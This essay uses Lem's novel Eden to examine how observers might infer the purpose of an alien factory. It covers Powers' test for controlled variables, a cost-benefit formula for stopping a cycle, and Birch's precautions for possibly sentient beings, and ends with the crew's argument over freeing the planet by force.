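| The objects are a by-product | Their shape depends on heat and flow | Polished surfaces, and sockets for joining other parts |
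| The factory is malfunctioning | Many kinds of defect, which get worse over time | Pieces that stay uniform for years |
| It is a test or maintenance run | Something measures the pieces, or the run ends on schedule | Good and bad pieces get the same treatment for ever |
| It is a display or message | It changes when watchers arrive or leave | It ignores them |
| It is play or ritual | Somebody takes part, and takes care over how each step goes | Nobody comes, and nobody corrects mistakes |
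| It is a natural process | Simpler versions of it exist elsewhere on the planet | Records of a builder |
| None of these | Every other row fits badly | One row keeps making correct predictions |

The last row is there because Chamberlin's "every" is out of reach, and the right explanation may be one that nobody has thought of.

### What the second day showed

On the first day, the black objects in the trough all looked the same. On the second day, the crew found strange evidence in other parts of the building, where pieces had anywhere from two to eight horns and a whole section was processing nothing.

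If the loop serves a purpose, such as keeping the material from spoiling, the misshapen pieces would do no harm, since a lump with eight horns melts as well as one with two. But it would be odd for such a machine to make valves and pipe joints at all. The empty section is harder to explain, because an empty loop can't keep anything from spoiling. Neither discovery is surprising in a neglected plant, where some parts wear out sooner than others, the supply fails in one place, and the machinery keeps running because nobody switches it off.

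To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a neglected plant has a 60% chance of producing defects like these and a 20% chance of containing an empty section, while for a plant with a useful loop the chances are 30% and 2%. The defects then favour neglect by two to one and the empty section by ten to one, which makes 20 to one together if the two discoveries are independent. An observer who first thought the useful loop four times as likely as neglect would now be about 83% confident of neglect. The evidence is weaker if a single local fault could cause both in an otherwise useful plant.

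Even strong evidence of neglect wouldn't show what the plant was for, or whether all of it was malfunctioning. Although the Engineer felt that the object could never work, the section the crew saw on the first day had no visible defects and may have been doing exactly what its builders intended. The melting could be a fault or a sensible way to deal with a full store. The crew could have learned more by marking a few pieces and following the material through several rounds. A worn part would probably make the same mistake each time, whereas a machine that was trying out shapes would vary them. A second visit a month later might have shown whether the plant was getting worse.

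### Finding out what a system defends

The American control theorist William Powers thought that living things act to keep what they perceive at a preferred level. IAPCT (2022), the international association for his theory, gives the familiar example of a thermostat, which holds a room at its setting when the weather changes or more people come in. The association's human example is somebody who marries despite disapproving parents and rival suitors.

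Powers devised a way to find out which quantity a system is controlling:

1. Guess a quantity that the system might be keeping steady.
2. Work out how far a small disturbance would shift that quantity if nothing opposed it.
3. Apply the disturbance and measure the shift.
4. If the quantity shifts by the full amount, drop the guess. If it shifts much less, find out what opposed the disturbance.
5. Where it is safe, stop the system from sensing the quantity. Control should then fail.
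6. Revise the guess and try a disturbance that would tell it apart from similar ones.

Take a room with a hidden heater. The observer guesses that something is controlling the temperature and opens a window, which ought to cool the room by 10 degrees. It cools by only one. For a simple heater that responds in proportion to the error,

e = D − Ge, so e = D/(1 + G)

D is the change the open window would cause by itself, e is the change that remains, and G is the degrees of warming the heater supplies for each degree of error. Here G is 9. Without control, G would be zero and the room would cool by the full 10 degrees.

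The observer now holds a candle near the thermostat on the wall, and the rest of the room gets colder. So the heater was controlling the temperature at the thermostat, not the temperature of the whole room. The two temperatures had been the same until the candle warmed the thermostat, and opening more windows would not have revealed the observer's mistake.

The fifth step rules out things that are merely stable, like the marble in a bowl, which has no sensor to cover up.

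Powers also made the test into a game. One player lays four coins on a table according to a secret rule. The other moves a coin. If the move breaks the rule, the first player corrects the arrangement, and otherwise says that there is no error. The second player has to work out the rule from these responses. Early guesses often fit every move so far but turn out to be wrong, because the responses to a few moves can fit both "the coins are in a line" and "the coins don't touch".

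The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes an experiment that Powers published in 1978, in which people used a joystick to keep a cursor where they wanted it. His theory predicts no reliable statistical relationship between what people see and what they do in such tasks. A skilled player keeps the cursor almost still, so its movements reveal little about those of the hand, which is cancelling a disturbance that doesn't appear on the screen. The player would seem to be moving the joystick for no reason to somebody who could see only the cursor and the hand.

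The test would be hard to use at Lem's factory. Its second step requires knowing what would happen without any control, and the crew understood too little of the machinery to predict this. They might have managed a crude version, such as covering one of the wells that shoot out glowing lumps to see whether the neighbouring wells sped up.

Even a successful test can show only what goal a system is pursuing, not what function that goal serves. A heater that holds a room at 19 degrees, for example, may be there to keep a baby warm or to grow orchids. The test also misses any goal the system isn't pursuing at the time.

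The test can also harm the subject, and an observer can miss the harm if the subject keeps the measured quantity steady. For example, a person in a cold room keeps a normal body temperature by shivering. An observer who measured only body temperature would record a successful experiment while the person became more and more exhausted. Anyone using the test should therefore start with small disturbances and watch how hard the subject is working as well as how steady the quantity stays.

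### A visitor comes through the hole

The observer may also hurt somebody who wasn't part of the experiment. In Lem's novel, the inhabitants build a glassy wall around the ship. The crew burn through it with a weapon on their armoured vehicle, the Defender, leaving the edges of the hole radioactive. When the Engineer cut an earlier gap, he warned the others to stay in the ship for half an hour, or better still to send out a robot first to measure the radiation. But the doubler scientist who wants to meet them walks in through a hole in the wall, and nobody realises he has been exposed until a Geiger counter starts clicking in the laboratory.

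The Physicist and the Doctor disagree about what to do next. The Physicist believes that the doubler is dying and has a few clear hours left, and he thinks anybody in that position would want to finish what they came for. The Doctor says that the doubler is his patient, that the crew are responsible for the injury, and that it is nobody else's business. While the Doctor is out of the room, the Physicist acts out the situation with coloured chalk, contaminated sand and the Geiger counter until the doubler understands that he is going to die. The doubler then refuses to lie down and spends the day talking. Almost everything the crew ever learn about the factory comes from this conversation.

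The Physicist let the visitor choose, which the Doctor's plan to isolate him would not have allowed. But the Physicist presented a guess as a certainty. He had no experience of how radiation affects doublers, and the Doctor later reported that the visitor would live.

### When is it right to stop the cycle?

Suppose an observer would like to switch the factory off, perhaps to make the building safe to explore. Let p be the chance that the cycle matters to someone. Stopping it brings a gain B if it matters to nobody, and does harm H if it does matter. On average, stopping is better than leaving it alone only if

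(1 − p)B > pH, which means p < B/(B + H)

If B is 1 and H is 99, the limit is 1%. An observer who is 98% sure that the cycle is useless to everyone should still leave it running, because the possible harm from stopping it is 99 times the likely gain.

The formula assumes a single choice between stopping for good and doing nothing. Often the observer can take a smaller, reversible step instead. If a one-hour pause would bring a gain of 0.1 and could do harm of only 1, the limit rises to about 9%.

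It also leaves out the value of waiting. Suppose that an inspection would reveal for certain whether the cycle matters, and that the time and trouble amount to 0.1 on the same scale. The average results are then:

| Chance that the cycle matters | Stop now | Never stop | Inspect, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.895 |
| 5% | −4 | 0 | 0.85 |

In the first row, the formula permits the observer to stop the cycle at once, but inspecting first is still better. In the second, the formula rules out stopping, although an inspection would probably show that stopping was safe. Real inspections are less reliable than the ones assumed here, and some require taking the machine apart.

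Waiting can be harmful, because the cycle itself may be hurting someone. If stopping it has a probability q of preventing harm K, the limit becomes (B + qK)/(B + H). With a 3% chance of preventing a harm of 99, the limit rises from 1% to about 4%. The crew in *Eden* face this problem more with the society around the factory than with the factory itself.

H is the hardest number to estimate. If it were 999 instead of 99, the limit would fall to 0.1%, and anyone who can imagine a large enough disaster can use the formula to forbid stopping anything. The calculation is most useful for identifying which guess a decision depends on. It doesn't supply that guess or settle whether observers have any right to trade their own convenience against someone else's loss.

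### Something that can suffer

The "someone" in the formula could be whatever performs the cycle. Sentience here means the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. It doesn't require cleverness or a purpose that others can recognise. A torpedo has a goal and a chess computer solves difficult problems, but there is little reason to think that either feels anything. A newborn baby can't do much that looks purposeful. Until the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborns with little or no pain relief, partly because many doctors believed that babies' brains were too immature to feel pain. In 1987, Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues reported that premature babies who received a strong painkiller during surgery had smaller stress reactions and fewer complications.

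Repetitive behaviour that gets nowhere can be a sign of suffering. Captive bears and big cats sometimes walk the same few metres for hours. In 2004, Georgia Mason and Naomi Latham reviewed research on such habits and found that conditions that increase them usually make animals' welfare worse. But among animals kept in the same poor conditions, the ones that pace may be coping better than the ones that don't. A keeper who blocked the path because the pacing seemed pointless could make the animal's life worse.

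Lem's crew make a worse mistake when they shoot one of the planet's inhabitants before they know that such beings exist. They return from the factory to find that something has cleared out the soil they had shovelled into the ship's cabins while digging their way to the surface, and has left it outside in a long bank covered with slime. They can think of no reason for this and suppose that the intruder was some sort of giant earthworm. The next morning they find it among torn cables in the engine room, as big as an elephant and trembling. The Physicist whispers that it is alive, and the Engineer shoots it as a precaution.

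It was a doubler. Much later the crew learn that doublers can feed directly on some minerals, and they guess that this one was hungry and wanted the soil because it was loose. It may have escaped from the settlement in the south. The Engineer's precaution was meant to protect only the six people in the ship.

### Birch's precautions

In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch proposes rules for dealing with beings that may be sentient. He earlier led a review for the British government that examined more than 300 studies of octopuses, crabs and related animals. Parliament then included these animals in a new welfare law.

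Birch starts from a duty that people with very different moral views can accept: to avoid causing needless suffering, whether on purpose or through carelessness. He calls a being a "sentience candidate" if there is evidence that makes its sentience a realistic possibility, one it would be irresponsible to ignore. The evidence must also be rich enough for people to work out what might harm the being and what precautions would help. Birch counts insects as candidates. He calls beings that fall short but might qualify after more research, such as snails, "investigation priorities".

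When an animal is a candidate for sentience, people must consider which precautions would be proportionate to the risk, but they don't have to protect it as they would a human being. Birch wants experts to say what the evidence shows and citizens' assemblies to decide what is proportionate, because that depends on values as well as facts. An assembly would ask whether a precaution is permissible in principle, adequate to the risk, no more burdensome than necessary, and consistent with how society treats similar risks. The framework avoids guesswork about p, the probability of sentience, because nobody has to put a number on it.

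Some scientists think this kind of precaution goes too far. In 2024 Ben Diggles and colleagues argued that laws to protect fish and aquatic invertebrates went further than the evidence justified, and could have harmful side effects, including on food supplies. Mason and Michelle Lavery had pointed out in 2022 that many supposed signs of pain also occur without any conscious experience. For example, an animal whose spinal cord has been cut can still pull its foot away from something harmful. A defender of Birch can accept these points, since Birch asks for a realistic possibility rather than proof, but they make it harder to say when a possibility is realistic.

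Other critics want to go further than Birch. The philosopher Jeff Sebo would give some moral weight to any being with a non-negligible chance of sentience, and has suggested that one in a thousand is enough. The philosopher Kristin Andrews argues that scientists should assume all animals are conscious and study how their consciousness differs, instead of using lists of signs to decide which animals are conscious. Her proposal would simplify matters on Earth, but it would not help anyone decide whether an unfamiliar thing was more like an animal or a factory.

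Birch's second condition is awkward for the same reason. Observers have to understand a being fairly well before they can say what would harm it, so the strangest beings are the least likely to qualify. Lem's factory, with its half-liquid material and self-sealing wall, would probably be an investigation priority at most. Birch could fairly answer that precautions designed in complete ignorance might do more harm than good. That is a good reason to investigate gently, but it offers little protection to a being that nobody has yet learned how to study.

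Members of the citizens' assemblies have a conflict of interest, because they eat fish and use pesticides, and the animals affected by their decisions can't take part. Leaving the judgement to experts would not remove this conflict, and would give the public less reason to accept the result.

### The argument about freeing the planet

By the end of the novel, the crew know that a government that officially doesn't exist has ruined thousands of lives, and they have seen a crowd of doublers running from a cloud of burning gas. The Captain asks whether they should leave. Everyone agrees except the Doctor, who says he is still thinking. The Captain reminds him that he had wanted to know how to help and begins to say that now he knows, but the Doctor quietly answers that he doesn't know.

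That night the Engineer and the Captain argue while they prepare for take-off. The Engineer can't understand why nobody on the planet rebels. The Captain thinks people can't organise against something they have no words for, since even the deformities are officially called a disease. The Engineer suggests staying to learn the language properly and find out how the government works, after which they could arm the doublers. The Captain asks whether he would really hand the Defender's weapon to unfortunates like the mutant doubler the crew took in before the scientist came. The Engineer says the crew could begin the job themselves, and agrees that this might mean freeing the planet by force.

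The Captain objects to liberating the doublers for several reasons. They are not human, and the crew know them only through a computer that translates badly. Nobody from space imposed this system on them. They are not a child who has taken a wrong turn and needs to be led out by the hand. A liberation would begin with killing, and as the fighting got worse the crew would think less and less about whom they killed, until they were killing only to clear a way forward or back. The Engineer replies that by this reasoning the Captain would put up with anything.

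The Engineer's reply answers some of these objections. People can suffer just as much under a home-grown tyranny as under a foreign one, and most of the doublers didn't choose theirs. Being nonhuman doesn't make their suffering less important either. The Captain's stronger points are about the crew's ignorance and the nature of war. The crew have one main informant, and they don't know who governs, what would replace the government or who would fight for it. Canada understood much more about the people whose potlatch it banned, and still did great damage.

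Gawrońska points out that the crew's professions seem chosen to equip them for almost any problem. But none of the six is a linguist or a historian, which may be why they find it easier to discuss weapons than a year's stay to learn the language. The Captain never really answers that part of the Engineer's suggestion. Staying would have been risky, since they expected the inhabitants to attack again, but it would have left them more choices than either a war or an immediate departure.

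The Doctor asked the visitor whether the crew could do anything for his people. The computer translated the reply as "zero". This may have meant that nothing would help, that he wanted no help, or that the question made no sense to him. He had given the same answer when the crew asked what he would do once he was well.

Leaving has victims too. The visitor has recovered, but he refuses to go with the crew or return to his own people. As shells begin to land nearby, he and another doubler stand beside the ship's engines and don't move away. The Captain orders the launch. Afterwards he asks whether the two stayed there. The Engineer says the visitor wanted it that way, because he would rather be killed by the crew than by his own people. The Captain asks if he really thinks so, and the Engineer says he is sure.
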